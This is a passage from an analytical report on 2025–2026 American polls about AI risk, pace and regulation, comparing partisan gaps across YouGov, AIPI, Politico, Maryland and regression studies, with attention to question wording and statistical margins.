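Across the 2026 polls, estimates of how well party predicts attitudes vary most on the pace of AI. In May, 71% of Americans told the Economist/YouGov poll that AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Phi was 0.10 in that poll and 0.05 in YouGov's next one, three weeks later. Ortutay and Sanders reported that a smaller share, 64%, said the same in the Associated Press and NORC poll of late September, but the party gap was roughly 25 points, which gives a phi of about 0.26.

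The difference comes almost entirely from Republicans. Democrats said "too fast" about as often in all three polls, while the Republican share was about two-thirds in both YouGov polls and about half in NORC's September poll. Either many Republicans stopped thinking AI was moving too fast over the summer, or the Republicans who volunteer for YouGov's panel differ from those NORC recruits at random. Repeating the NORC question in 2027, or running an autumn YouGov poll with the spring wording, would help show which explanation is right.

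A question about pace is also closer to policy than a question about risk. Saying that AI is developing too fast comes close to saying that it should be slowed down, and Trump's administration opposes binding rules that might slow it. A Republican can fear extinction without disagreeing with the president, but it is harder to call for a slower pace without doing so. This could explain why the party gap on pace would widen before the gap on extinction. However, YouGov's latest party figures on extinction are from the spring, so that gap may also have widened by autumn.

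Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* found in March 2026 that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. An enthusiast could give that answer as readily as a critic, so the question does not measure disapproval.

### Believing in the risk and accepting a slowdown

Respondents to two Politico polls in 2026 weighed AI safety against competition with China. The May poll divided Trump's 2024 voters into those who identify with his MAGA movement and those who don't. Among the non-MAGA voters, 54% gave priority to making AI safe and well regulated, even if China then developed it faster. Among MAGA voters, 42% chose safety and 42% chose developing AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards.

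The figure for Trump voters as a whole must lie between 42% and 54%. Politico gave no matching figure for Harris voters, so the gap between Trump and Harris voters is unknown. But the 12-point difference within Trump's coalition is larger than any party gap on extinction in YouGov's tables or the Massachusetts poll.

Politico did publish other answers by vote:

| Answer, May 2026 | Harris voters | Trump voters | Gap by vote |
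|---|---|---|---|
| The federal government should set AI rules | 51% | 59% | −8 |
| States should set them | 27% | 24% | +3 |
| The administration has done enough to ensure the US leads on AI | 26% | 43% (non-MAGA), 55% (MAGA) | −17 to −29 |

Harris voters were less supportive of federal rule-making than Trump voters, although Democrats usually favor a larger federal role. The likely reason is that people view the federal government more favorably when their own party holds the presidency. The gap was widest on the last question, where respondents judged the Trump administration directly.

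A September Politico poll, which Goddard summarized, asked about the risk and the trade-off separately. It found that 63% saw a real possibility of destruction, while respondents split on slowing down. If half accepted a slowdown and half rejected it, at least 13% of all respondents saw the danger and still rejected a slowdown. The true figure is probably higher, since some people will have accepted a slowdown for other reasons, such as jobs.

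There is nothing inconsistent in that combination. Whether a slowdown makes sense to someone depends on at least two comparisons:

benefit of slowing = reduction in the chance of catastrophe × harm of a catastrophe

cost of slowing = increase in the chance that China leads × harm if China leads

Two voters who agree on how likely an AI catastrophe is can still disagree about whether to slow AI development. One of them may doubt, for example, that an American slowdown would reduce the danger if Chinese developers carried on. Trump's voters cared more about keeping an American lead, so the party gap is probably wider on slowing down than on the risk itself. Goddard's summary doesn't give percentages by vote, so we can't tell from it how much wider.

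### Grouping people by vote instead of party

YouGov's tables make it possible to compare the party gap with the gap by vote in the same survey:

| Question and date | Gap by party | Gap by presidential vote |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, March 2025 | +3 | +2 |
| Extinction, spring 2026 | +4 | +5 |
| Negative effect on society, March 2024 | −18 | −12 |
| Negative effect on society, March 2025 | +2 | +10 |
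| Negative effect on society, spring 2026 | +10 | +9 |

In March 2025, YouGov found that 41% of Democrats but 49% of Harris voters expected AI to harm society. Grouping respondents by party would have shown agreement between the two sides, while grouping them by vote would have shown a 10-point divide. This is probably partly because the party figure includes Democrats who did not vote, and nonvoters tend to follow politics less and have fewer firm opinions. In that survey, 14% of Democrats were not sure about AI's effect on society, compared with 8% of Harris voters.

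Vote has one advantage for measuring trends, because a person's 2024 vote doesn't change and people who switch parties afterwards can't alter the gap. This advantage disappears when the trend spans an election. The March 2024 figure in the table compares 2020 Biden and Trump voters, so part of the change by the following year comes from using a different election.

### Wording, uncertainty and low priority

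The share of Americans who appear to believe in catastrophic risk depends much more on the question than on the respondent's party. The lowest figure is in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), and the highest is from a Quinnipiac poll cited in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026).

| What respondents said | Poll | Share |
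|---|---|---|
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| They are concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, spring 2026 | 45% |
| AI will threaten the future of humanity | UMass Amherst, April 2025 | 56% |
| There is a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity | Politico, September 2026 | 63% |
| They are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73% |

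Differences in dates and samples explain some of this 46-point range, but wording probably explains most of it. "Concerned" is especially ambiguous. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may be very concerned because the outcome would be so terrible, while someone who puts it at 20% may have decided not to think about it. Rethink Priorities, a research group, has avoided this problem by asking for a percentage.

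Soon after introducing its question, YouGov tested it in its second survey of April 2023 by removing earlier questions that might have alarmed people, letting them say that extinction by AI was impossible, and listing eight other threats. Again, 46% were concerned about extinction by AI. But only 43% were concerned about human extinction in general, while 66% were concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons. Anyone concerned about one cause of extinction should also be concerned about extinction in general, so naming a specific cause evidently makes people express more concern. If it does so equally in both parties, the totals are too high but the party gap is about right.

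Asking people to choose between threats can reverse the party gap. In August 2025, YouGov let people pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans picked AI, a gap of −6 points and a phi of −0.08. The gap is within the margin of error, and the limit of three choices may have produced it. More Democrats (56%) than Republicans (12%) picked climate change, which left Democrats with fewer choices for other threats.

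**"Not sure" answers.** In spring 2026, 18% of adults were not sure whether they were concerned about AI ending humanity. If these answers are counted, the gap between Democrats and Republicans, with Democrats more concerned, grew from 3 points in March 2025 to 4 points a year later. If they are left out, the gap shrank from 5 points to 1, because the share of Republicans who were not sure rose from 10% to 17% while the share of Democrats fell from 15% to 12%. Neither change in the gap is statistically significant.

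Differences in how much people say they know about AI probably explain little of the party gap in concern about extinction. Half of the adults in YouGov's March 2024 survey said they knew not much or nothing about AI. At the end of 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all adults. In August 2025, 17% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said they understood the issues around AI a great deal. If those people are about 14 points more likely to be concerned than everyone else, the difference in claimed knowledge would add only about 1 point to the party gap. What people say they know is also a poor guide to what they do know. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), based on a survey of 5,154 adults, found that using AI seemed to raise confidence considerably faster than knowledge.

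In the poll of 3,008 registered voters that Jain described, only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. About 2% of voters named AI and also thought it was likely to cause human extinction, while another quarter thought extinction was likely but did not name AI. Most voters who prioritize AI therefore seem to have reasons other than extinction.

The small party gap is also hard to project into the future because people give the issue low priority. Carsey and Layman argued that people who don't much care about an issue tend to adopt their party's view once they know what it is. That describes nearly everyone who fears extinction by AI, so the gap could widen quickly if Democratic and Republican leaders began to disagree openly about the danger.

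## Polls on regulation and the effect of question wording

Most polls on regulating AI find majorities in favor in both parties, but the gap between the parties depends heavily on the wording. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked likely voters two questions about a formal safety review for the most advanced AI models. When it asked whether they supported the idea, 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said yes. When it asked them to choose between a formal review and "light-touch oversight", 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans chose the review.

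### AIPI and its methods

Daniel Colson founded the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) in 2023 to campaign for policies against catastrophic risks from AI. AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* announced that the group would "gauge and shape public opinion" and use its polls to pressure lawmakers. According to AIPI's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), it also has a sister advocacy organization, the AI Policy Network.

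YouGov carried out AIPI's first poll, of 1,001 voters, in July 2023. Voters backed a federal agency to regulate AI by more than three to one, and Republicans backed it by two to one.

AIPI now recruits respondents from opt-in web panels. It weights them by gender, race, education, age and presidential vote, gives less weight to people who fail attention checks, and counts people who only lean toward a party as independents. AIPI reports that YouGov got similar results when it repeated some of AIPI's questions in 2023. That supports AIPI's choice of panel, but it doesn't show whether the wording was fair, because YouGov used the same wording.

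### Party gaps on AIPI's repeated questions

The table compares four polls by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI). The earliest, *AIPI Survey*, is dated May 3, probably 2024, and *AIPI Toplines* followed in 2025. *Generic Toplines* (2026) covers likely voters in ten toss-up House districts, and *AI Toplines* (2026) covers likely voters nationwide. Each cell gives the percentage of Democrats, the percentage of Republicans and the gap between them.

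| Answer | May 2024 | January 2025 | January 2026 | June 2026 | Phi, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 53, 73 (−20) | 48, 53 (−5) | 68, 62 (+6) | 61, 52 (+9) | 0.09 |
| Safety rules rather than no regulation | | 74, 74 (0) | 85, 78 (+7) | 82, 77 (+5) | 0.06 |
| Ban on more powerful AI rather than no regulation | | 47, 48 (−1) | 71, 58 (+13) | 73, 56 (+17) | 0.18 |
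| Ban rather than safety rules | | 16, 25 (−9) | 26, 20 (+6) | 26, 18 (+8) | 0.10 |
| Put the federal AI testing body into law | | 63, 48 (+15) | 53, 52 (+1) | 67, 66 (+1) | 0.01 |
| Restrict AI exports to adversaries | 60, 76 (−16) | 62, 66 (−4) | 45, 55 (−10) | 61, 72 (−11) | −0.12 |

Republicans were at first more concerned than Democrats, but Democrats later became more concerned, as also happened on YouGov's question about AI's effect on society. Support for a ban on more powerful systems moved the same way. The gap between a ban and no regulation changed by 18 points, with a margin of error of about 13 points if Democrats and Republicans each made up about a third of the January 2025 sample, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But AIPI switched to polling likely voters during that period, and they may be more partisan than other people. The gap grew by only 4 points between the two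 2026 polls, both of likely voters.

The May 2024 poll found an even wider gap on another question. In that poll, 43% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans agreed that it would be good to stop or significantly slow AI progress, a gap of −33 (phi = −0.34). In late June of that year, AIPI found no gap on a different question about pace. Time reported that 75% of each party preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be first. Other polls from that period also found Republicans more worried about AI than Democrats, but by less than the May figure would suggest.

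The partisan gap over the federal testing body disappeared after both the body and the question changed. In January 2025, AIPI asked about the AI Safety Institute and described its mission as protecting public safety, individual rights and national security. Later that year, the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. AIPI's new question mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and American leadership. Republicans may have become more supportive because of the new description or because their own president had endorsed the body, but these polls can't distinguish between the two explanations.

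### How small the gaps were in June 2026

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's report on the June poll, calls partisan differences "negligible". AIPI mostly used forced choices, in which respondents pick one of two policies or say they are not sure. It also asked whether people supported individual proposals, usually after giving them an argument for and an argument against.

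| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap | Margin on gap | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want a guaranteed "off switch" | 88% | 83% | +5 | ±7.1 | 0.07 |
| Guardrails rather than no regulation | 82% | 77% | +5 | ±8.1 | 0.06 |
| Guardrails rather than a ban | 64% | 69% | −5 | ±9.5 | −0.05 |
| Formal review rather than light-touch oversight | 76% | 64% | +12 | ±9.2 | 0.13 |
| Support a formal review | 64% | 66% | −2 | ±9.6 | −0.02 |
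| Required review rather than voluntary review | 70% | 62% | +8 | ±9.5 | 0.08 |
| Support government safety testing | 56% | 65% | −9 | ±9.8 | −0.09 |
| Support a bill requiring safety tests | 72% | 72% | 0 | ±9.0 | 0.00 |
| Ban local data centers rather than leave their AI unregulated | 63% | 49% | +14 | ±9.9 | 0.14 |
| Ban local data centers rather than allow them with AI guardrails | 44% | 29% | +15 | ±9.6 | 0.16 |

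AIPI's own toplines show five party gaps wider than the 11-point gap on export controls, which the report says was the widest. The largest, 17 points, was on whether to ban more powerful AI or leave it unregulated. The report's chart of 15 party comparisons leaves out all five.

The margins follow from the party sizes and the design effect. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) lists 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans. A random sample of 1,007 people would have an overall margin of 3.1 points, but the institute reports 4.2, so the design effect is (4.2 ÷ 3.1)², or about 1.85. The gap between the parties in support for guardrails over no regulation has a standard error of 4.15 points and a margin of 8.1 points.

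The true gap could be anywhere from −3 to +13, so the estimate is not significantly different from zero. That doesn't show the gap is small. A poll of 50 people would show hardly any statistically significant gaps, even on abortion, because a sample that small can miss large differences.

To show that a gap is small, an analyst has to decide in advance what counts as small, say 5 points in either direction, and then check that the data rule out anything larger. The usual method, an equivalence test, requires both of these to be true:

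gap − 1.645 × SE > −5 points

gap + 1.645 × SE < +5 points

On guardrails, the range for the gap between the parties runs from −2 to +12 points, so the poll rules out a gap of more than about 12 points but not one of 10. Even on the testing bill, where the two parties gave identical answers, the range is about −8 to +8. AIPI would need to poll about 2,560 people in each party, or roughly 7,300 likely voters in total, to have an 80% chance of passing this statistical test if the true gap were zero.

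In AIPI's January poll of 2,830 voters, 77% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans supported the testing bill. With the margin of error, the gap could range from about 3 points more support among Republicans to 5 points more among Democrats. Support for guardrails was 7 points higher among Democrats, with a margin of error of 4.5 points, so the parties did differ on that question in the districts polled.

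Six of the 25 AI questions in the June poll had partisan gaps larger than their margins of error, whereas chance alone would produce one or two. "Negligible" describes the gaps on the testing bill and the off switch reasonably well, but not those on policies that would stop development or construction. The word is easier to defend when the AI gaps are compared with those in American politics generally. In the same poll, 5% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance, a gap of −76 points.

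### Other pollsters and other wordings

Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) asked whether AI needs significant, some or minimal regulation. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* offered a choice between government regulation and leaving AI to the free market. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported a Fox News poll conducted by one Democratic and one Republican firm. The firms drew names at random from a national voter file and interviewed about three-quarters of the respondents by phone, according to Fox News (2026).

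Two other surveys used less common designs. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) surveyed Republicans for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave people background information and arguments on both sides before asking for a decision. It published the 2025 questionnaire in *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and newer results in *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

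| Poll | Respondents | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, April 2026 | 2,840 voters | AI needs significant regulation | 65% | 54% | +11 | 0.11 |
| Fox News, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Protect the public rather than promote innovation | 83% | 77% | +6 | 0.08 |
| Fox News, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Coordinate with other countries rather than act alone | about 60% | about 40% | about +20 | about 0.20 |
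| Rasmussen Reports, September 2026 | 1,074 likely voters | Government needs to regulate AI (64% overall) | no figure | no figure | | |
| Institute for Family Studies, 2026 | voters, grouped by vote | Fine AI companies for harm (43% to 70% overall, depending on the harm) | no figure | no figure | | |
| ARI, May 2026 | 750 Republicans | Require independent security testing by law | not asked | 71% | | |
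| Maryland, summer 2025 | 1,202 adults | Test AI that makes important decisions before use | 81% | 84% | −3 | −0.04 |
| Maryland, February 2026 | 2,509 adults | Test AI that makes important decisions before use | 82% | 78% | +4 | 0.05 |
| Maryland, February 2026 | 2,509 adults | Create a federal AI agency | 85% | 79% | +6 | 0.08 |
| Maryland, February 2026 | 2,509 adults | Negotiate a treaty on large-scale AI | 82% | 78% | +4 | 0.05 |

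Verasight called the 11-point partisan edge "large," while AIPI counted an 11-point gap on export controls among negligible differences.

### Which features go with a wide gap

The widest gap on domestic regulation, +24 points, comes from Annenberg's "too little" question, which asks people to judge the government's record. Questions about specific rules for developers, rather than the government's record, mostly have gaps of 12 points or less.

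Linking a policy to the current administration seems to raise Republican support relative to Democratic support. When AIPI described government safety testing as something the federal government was already doing with companies, and formal review as something White House officials were considering, the party gaps were −9 and −2. When it instead asked people to choose between required and voluntary review, or between formal review and light-touch oversight, the gaps were +8 and +12. This fits the president's-party effect, though the questions also differed in other ways. ARI told Republicans that Trump was considering a plan to test advanced systems before release, and 76% supported it. ARI did not ask Democrats or try a version without Trump's name, so its poll can't show how the name affected the party gap.

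Mentioning the drawbacks of regulation doesn't reliably divide the parties. AIPI told respondents that the testing bill could slow innovation and give government too much control, yet found no party gap. In the 2025 Maryland survey, Republicans were 4 to 12 points more likely than Democrats to find each of the five arguments against testing before use convincing, but 84% of Republicans still favored it. Majorities of both parties found every argument on both sides convincing, which suggests that many people will agree with almost any reasonable argument. The survey had no comparison group that answered without reading the arguments. An apparently earlier Maryland survey, reported by The Fulcrum, had a gap of +12 on testing (88% and 76%), so the gap isn't always narrow when people hear both sides.

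Republicans are more supportive than Democrats of rules meant to keep technology from adversaries, such as export controls, but less supportive of regulation when a question gives China as the reason not to regulate. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) found that most voters wanted stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Republicans were more opposed than Democrats, but more Republicans favored the rules than opposed them. Swartz gives no party percentages. AIPI's June 2024 question presented security as a reason for caution and being first as a reason for speed, which may be why the parties tied. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll that also found majorities for caution across the board when the alternative was rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

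The partisan gap in support for guardrails depended on the alternative offered. Democrats were 5 points more likely than Republicans to choose guardrails over no regulation, but 5 points less likely to choose the same guardrails over a ban, because more Democrats preferred the ban, the stricter option.

If everyone who preferred a ban to guardrails would also prefer a ban to no regulation, those people account for 8 points of the 17-point gap between a ban and no regulation. The other 9 points come from people who chose a ban over no regulation but not over guardrails, which Democrats were more likely than Republicans to do.

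Changing the alternative offered in the question had much less effect on the party gap over data centers. When AIPI offered guardrails rather than unregulated AI as the alternative to a local ban, support for the ban fell by about 20 points in each party, but the gap only went from +14 to +15.

The parties differed sharply on international coordination in the Fox News poll but only slightly in AIPI's (55% and 49%, a gap of +6) and Maryland's. Fox News asked voters to choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently, which resembles an old foreign policy dispute. AIPI asked about shared safety standards and compared them to agreements on aviation and nuclear technology. Even a treaty may seem uncontroversial when pollsters don't present acting independently as the alternative.

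The number of answer options also affects the party gap. In January 2026, 60% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans told AIPI that states should be allowed to set their own AI rules, a gap of 15 points (phi = 0.15). In June, AIPI added a third option, letting states regulate until Congress acts. In that poll, 73% of Democrats and 67% of Republicans chose either the new option or unconditional support for state rules, a gap of 6 points. The samples differ, but the new option probably attracted Republicans who accept state laws for now and want a national standard later.

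### Comparisons and experiments

The questions in these comparisons differ in several ways at once, and sometimes the samples differ too. To isolate the effect of one phrase, a pollster has to assign the wordings at random, so that the people who see each version differ only by chance.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) reports using split-sample experiments for several topics, but its published toplines don't list the sizes of the halves. They do list separate sample sizes for two background questions that only some people answered, so everyone probably answered both questions about formal review. If so, the 14-point difference between the two party gaps has a margin of error of at most about 13 points and is probably real, though the first question could have influenced answers to the second. If AIPI did split the sample, the margin would be about 19 points, and chance could explain the whole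 difference.

### Whether advocacy polls manufacture consensus

Some questions in these polls leave little room for disagreement. ARI asked Republicans how the government should approach "risky AI systems" and offered a safety review like the one for new medicines, mandatory government approval before release, or "neither". About 91% picked one of the first two, but voluntary testing was not an option. AIPI told people that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI before asking whether they agreed that Congress should address it. 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans agreed, and such high agreement limits how wide the party gap can be.

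Question wording can greatly change poll results. A 2023 review by AI Impacts cited a Public First poll in which 33% wanted to slow AI development and 39% wanted it to continue at about the same pace. In AIPI's first poll that year, 72% preferred slowing down.

The choice of topics also affects how much agreement a poll finds. The Program for Public Consultation does not advocate policies, but it chose most of the proposals for its 2026 series because earlier surveys had found majorities for them in both parties. It found bipartisan support in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts, which is good evidence about those proposals but can't show how common such agreement is across AI policy.

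Pollsters without a stake in AI regulation also find majorities for it in both parties, so Republican support is not an artifact of the AI Policy Institute's polling. More than half of Republicans wanted significant regulation in Verasight's poll, said the government had done too little in Annenberg's, and supported strict regulation in the University of Massachusetts poll. Rasmussen's 64% to 26% result is consistent with these findings, though its public summary has no party breakdown.

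But the Republican majorities in those three polls were only 53% to 58%, compared with 77% for AIPI's guardrails, and the party gaps were +11 to +24. Fox News found a narrower gap, but its question was about putting the public interest ahead of innovation, which people can favor without supporting any particular law. The independent polls therefore support AIPI's claim of majorities in both parties much better than its claim that the differences between the parties are negligible.

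## Regression studies by Rethink Priorities and academic researchers

Party is usually a weak predictor of how Americans feel about AI once researchers control for other traits and attitudes. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) surveyed 1,330 adults in May 2024 and found no statistically significant effect of party on any of four general attitudes to AI. Women were more negative than men on all four. But a larger study from November 2023 concluded that beliefs about who will win and lose from AI already divide voters along party lines. The two studies measured different opinions with different methods, which probably explains most of the disagreement.

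### Modeling an opt-in sample

The research group Rethink Priorities ran its first large AI poll in April 2023 on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. Of the 2,523 adults it recruited, 2,444 passed its attention checks. It used multilevel regression and poststratification to estimate the views of all US adults from this sample.

The regression estimates how an answer varies with age, sex, race, household income, education, party and state. For a yes-or-no question, a simple version is:

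log odds of "yes" = a + age + sex + race + income + education + party + state + c × Republican vote share in the state

Each word on the right stands for the amount the model adds for people in that group. "Multilevel" means the model pulls its estimates for groups with few respondents, such as residents of a small state, towards the average.

Poststratification then divides the adult population into cells, such as white Democratic women in their thirties with a degree and a middling income in Ohio. The model predicts the share of "yes" answers in each cell and weights it by the cell's true size:

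population estimate = Σ(people in cell × predicted share) ÷ total population

Suppose that 70% of the Democrats in a sample have degrees, compared with 45% of Democrats in the country. If 80% of Democratic graduates and 60% of other Democrats support a rule, Democratic support is 74% in the sample and 69% after poststratification. Suppose also that 50% of Republicans in the sample have degrees, compared with 30% in the country, and that 60% of Republican graduates and 50% of other Republicans support the rule. Poststratification then lowers Republican support from 55% to 53%, and the party gap shrinks from 19 to 16 percentage points.

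The +16 gap is still a raw difference between the parties, because poststratification corrects the mix of people within each party but doesn't compare Democrats with Republicans of the same age or education.

The method assumes that volunteers think like other people in the same cell. Rethink Priorities tested part of this assumption by also weighting the sample by how often people use the internet, and the results hardly changed. Infrequent users tended to be more concerned about AI, but people who are never online, about 7% of adults in 2021, could not take part. The census doesn't ask about party, so a modeler also has to estimate the number of Democrats and Republicans in each cell from other surveys.

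### Party in the 2023 poll and the Pulse surveys

In the 2023 poll, the party gap depended on what people were asked to support. Rethink Priorities estimated that 70% of adults wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, with Democrats more in favor than Republicans or independents. It also estimated that 51% supported a pause on some kinds of AI research, but found no party difference on that question. It suggested one possible reason, which is that people pictured developers pausing without government involvement. Men, however, were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose the pause.

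Only 3% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans chose AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, a gap of −3 points (phi = −0.07). As in YouGov's 2025 question, Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to choose climate change, which left fewer of them to choose AI.

Pulse is Rethink Priorities' repeated survey of US adults. Its first wave ran from July to September 2024 and its second, with about 5,600 respondents, from February to April 2025. Both waves measured how much people worry in daily life about AI's effects on them and on society. In the second wave, Democrats worried more than Republicans, with independents in between. Women also worried more than men, and people with low incomes more than people with high incomes. The published account shows the size of the party differences only in charts and describes their direction, but doesn't give a party coefficient.

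In 2023, Rethink Priorities found relatively little variation in worry between demographic groups, while Pew found that Republicans were 13 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited. Both results can be right because the questions differ. Someone can be more concerned than excited about AI and still hardly think about it day to day. In the second Pulse wave, 56% of adults said they worried only a little or not at all.

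About half of the second wave, 2,818 people, also rated statements about AI from −3 (strong disagreement) to +3 (strong agreement):

| Statement | Average | Pattern by party |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, privacy and similar ethical problems are a concern | 1.4 | Agreement rises from Republicans to independents to Democrats |
| AI poses significant danger | 1.2 | Same |
| Ethical problems matter more than speculative harms | 1.0 | Same |
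| AI development should accelerate | −0.3 | Democrats and independents about equally negative, Republicans less so |

Every risk statement was more popular among Democrats, including the one that sets severe dangers aside as speculative. People who agreed with one statement also tended to agree with the others. Rethink Priorities took this as a sign that the public tends to worry about AI in general, whereas some advocates focus on either catastrophe or everyday harms and play down the other. If this general worry were stronger in one party, it would produce a small gap in the same direction on almost any question about risk.

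The group measured change over time using the probability of superiority (also called the area under the curve), which is the chance that a random adult from one survey worries more than a random adult from another. A value of 0.5 means no change. Comparing early 2025 with April 2023 gives 0.59, and with June 2023 gives 0.57. Between the two Pulse waves, the figure was only 0.51 (interval 0.50 to 0.52), so neither party's level of worry can have changed much unless the other party's moved the opposite way. Rethink Priorities planned a third wave for later in 2025 to see whether worry was leveling off.

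### Academic studies that found little effect of party

Palm and colleagues drew their respondents from Forthright, an online panel, and matched them to the census on age, gender, education, region and race. They measured concern by averaging answers about eight possible developments, including realistic photos and audio clips that spread false information to influence an election, over-policing of some communities and robot carers for the elderly. They also asked whether people supported further development of AI, whether its benefits outweigh its risks, and whether it will be good or bad for jobs, healthcare, public safety, education and quality of life. All four outcomes run from 1 to 7.

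Their regressions compare Democrats and Republicans with people in neither party, so the adjusted party gap is the Democratic coefficient minus the Republican one:

| Outcome | Democrat | Republican | Party gap | Women minus men | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | −0.01 | 0.03 | −0.04 | +0.27 | −0.26 |
| Support for development | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.03 | −0.36 | +0.86 |
| Benefits outweigh risks | 0.09 | 0.12 | −0.03 | −0.28 | +0.65 |
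| Expected effects are positive | 0.15 | 0.01 | +0.14 | −0.27 | +0.53 |

If the three political groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on each party gap is a little under 0.2 points. Judging by the fit statistics, answers on the concern scale typically differed from the model's predictions by about 1.3 points. The survey can therefore rule out an adjusted correlation between party and concern stronger than about 0.1, but not a weaker one. The Democratic coefficient for expected effects was close to significance (p = 0.06), so "no relation" is slightly too strong for that result.

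The controls matter more than the sample size for interpreting the null result. The model controls for people's faith in science, their belief that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI, and their belief that Silicon Valley's innovators should have the freedom to progress. The last two are close to being opinions on AI regulation. If Democrats are warier of AI because they are warier of unregulated companies, controlling for that attitude removes the partisan difference that a poll would show. The result means only that party adds little predictive power once a person's views on science, caution and innovation are known.

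In October 2025, a University of Wisconsin team asked 2,519 adults about AI and published simple percentages by party, without controls. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, called AI "a relatively nonpartisan issue". Nearly half of each party thought AI would be highly risky for society:

| Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Party gap | Phi |
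|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely risky for society | 48.7% | 49.5% | 47.0% | +1.7 | 0.02 |
| Very or extremely beneficial for society | 27.1% | 20.0% | 29.0% | −1.9 | −0.02 |
| Support federal funding for AI research | 54.3% | 39.2% | 44.6% | +9.7 | 0.10 |
| Support industry funding for AI research | 56.7% | 47.1% | 52.7% | +4.0 | 0.04 |

According to the summary, 84.2% of Republicans expect AI to be at least somewhat beneficial, which would make them 10 points more optimistic than Democrats. This seems to be an error, because the figures in the detailed table add up to 75.6% for Republicans and 75.5% for Democrats.

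With about 800 people in each party, the margin of error on each gap would be at least 5 points, so only the gap on federal funding is clearly different from zero. Education could account for part of that gap, since support was 19 points higher among college graduates than among people with no education beyond high school. Trump was president, so the president's-party effect can't explain why Democrats backed federal funding more. A more likely reason is that Democrats are generally more willing to spend federal money on research.

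Independents were the least enthusiastic group on benefits and on both kinds of funding. On benefits, they differed more from either party than the parties did from each other, which a two-party comparison leaves out. Wisconsin's results are good evidence that the parties saw similar risks in late 2025, especially because they involve no controls. However, they are less independent of the null result from May 2024 than they look, because both teams used the Forthright panel.

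*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey to predict support for slowing AI down and for banning smarter-than-human AI, data centers large enough to train it, and sentient machines. The survey asked 1,099 adults from May to July 2023 how liberal or conservative they were, but did not record their party. The study found a political difference, though pollsters have since seen its direction reverse.

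The coefficients below are standardized, so a coefficient of 0.10 means that support rises by a tenth of a standard deviation when the predictor rises by one standard deviation. The baseline model also includes income, education, race and exposure to AI, and the full model adds trust in government, AI companies and the technology.

| Predictor | Slowdown, baseline | Slowdown, full | Bans, baseline | Bans, full |
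|---|---|---|---|---|
| More conservative | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Female | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Older | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Perceived risk | not included | 0.49 | not included | 0.59 |
| Variance explained | 8% | 46% | 6% | 46% |

Conservatives were somewhat more supportive of bans, but no more supportive of a slowdown. Controlling for the trust measures barely reduced the conservative coefficient on bans, from 0.11 to 0.10. Also controlling for perceived risk reduced it to 0.04, which is not statistically significant. Conservatives therefore seem to have supported bans mainly because they thought AI was more dangerous. That fits psychological research from before ChatGPT, such as Castelo and Ward's *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and Pew's finding that Republicans were the more concerned party until 2025.

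The coefficient for party would probably have been even smaller. Abramowitz found that party and ideology correlated at about 0.68 in 2020. If party were related to support for bans only through ideology, the expected correlation between being a Democrat and supporting bans would be about −0.07. By June 2026, the AI Policy Institute found Democrats 17 points more likely than Republicans to choose a ban over no regulation. The questions differ, but a model fitted to 2023 data is a poor guide to which party is more supportive of bans now.

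### Beliefs about AI's winners and losers

The main evidence on the other side comes from *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, by Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three co-authors. In November 2023, YouGov asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians how AI would affect wages, hiring, consumer prices and product quality, and whether it would complement or replace workers. The researchers examined how people's answers related to one another, since whether AI becomes a party issue may depend on whom voters blame or credit for its effects.

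They sorted respondents by latent class analysis, a method for finding groups that nobody has observed directly. It assumes that the public consists of a few groups, and that people in the same group have the same chance of giving each answer:

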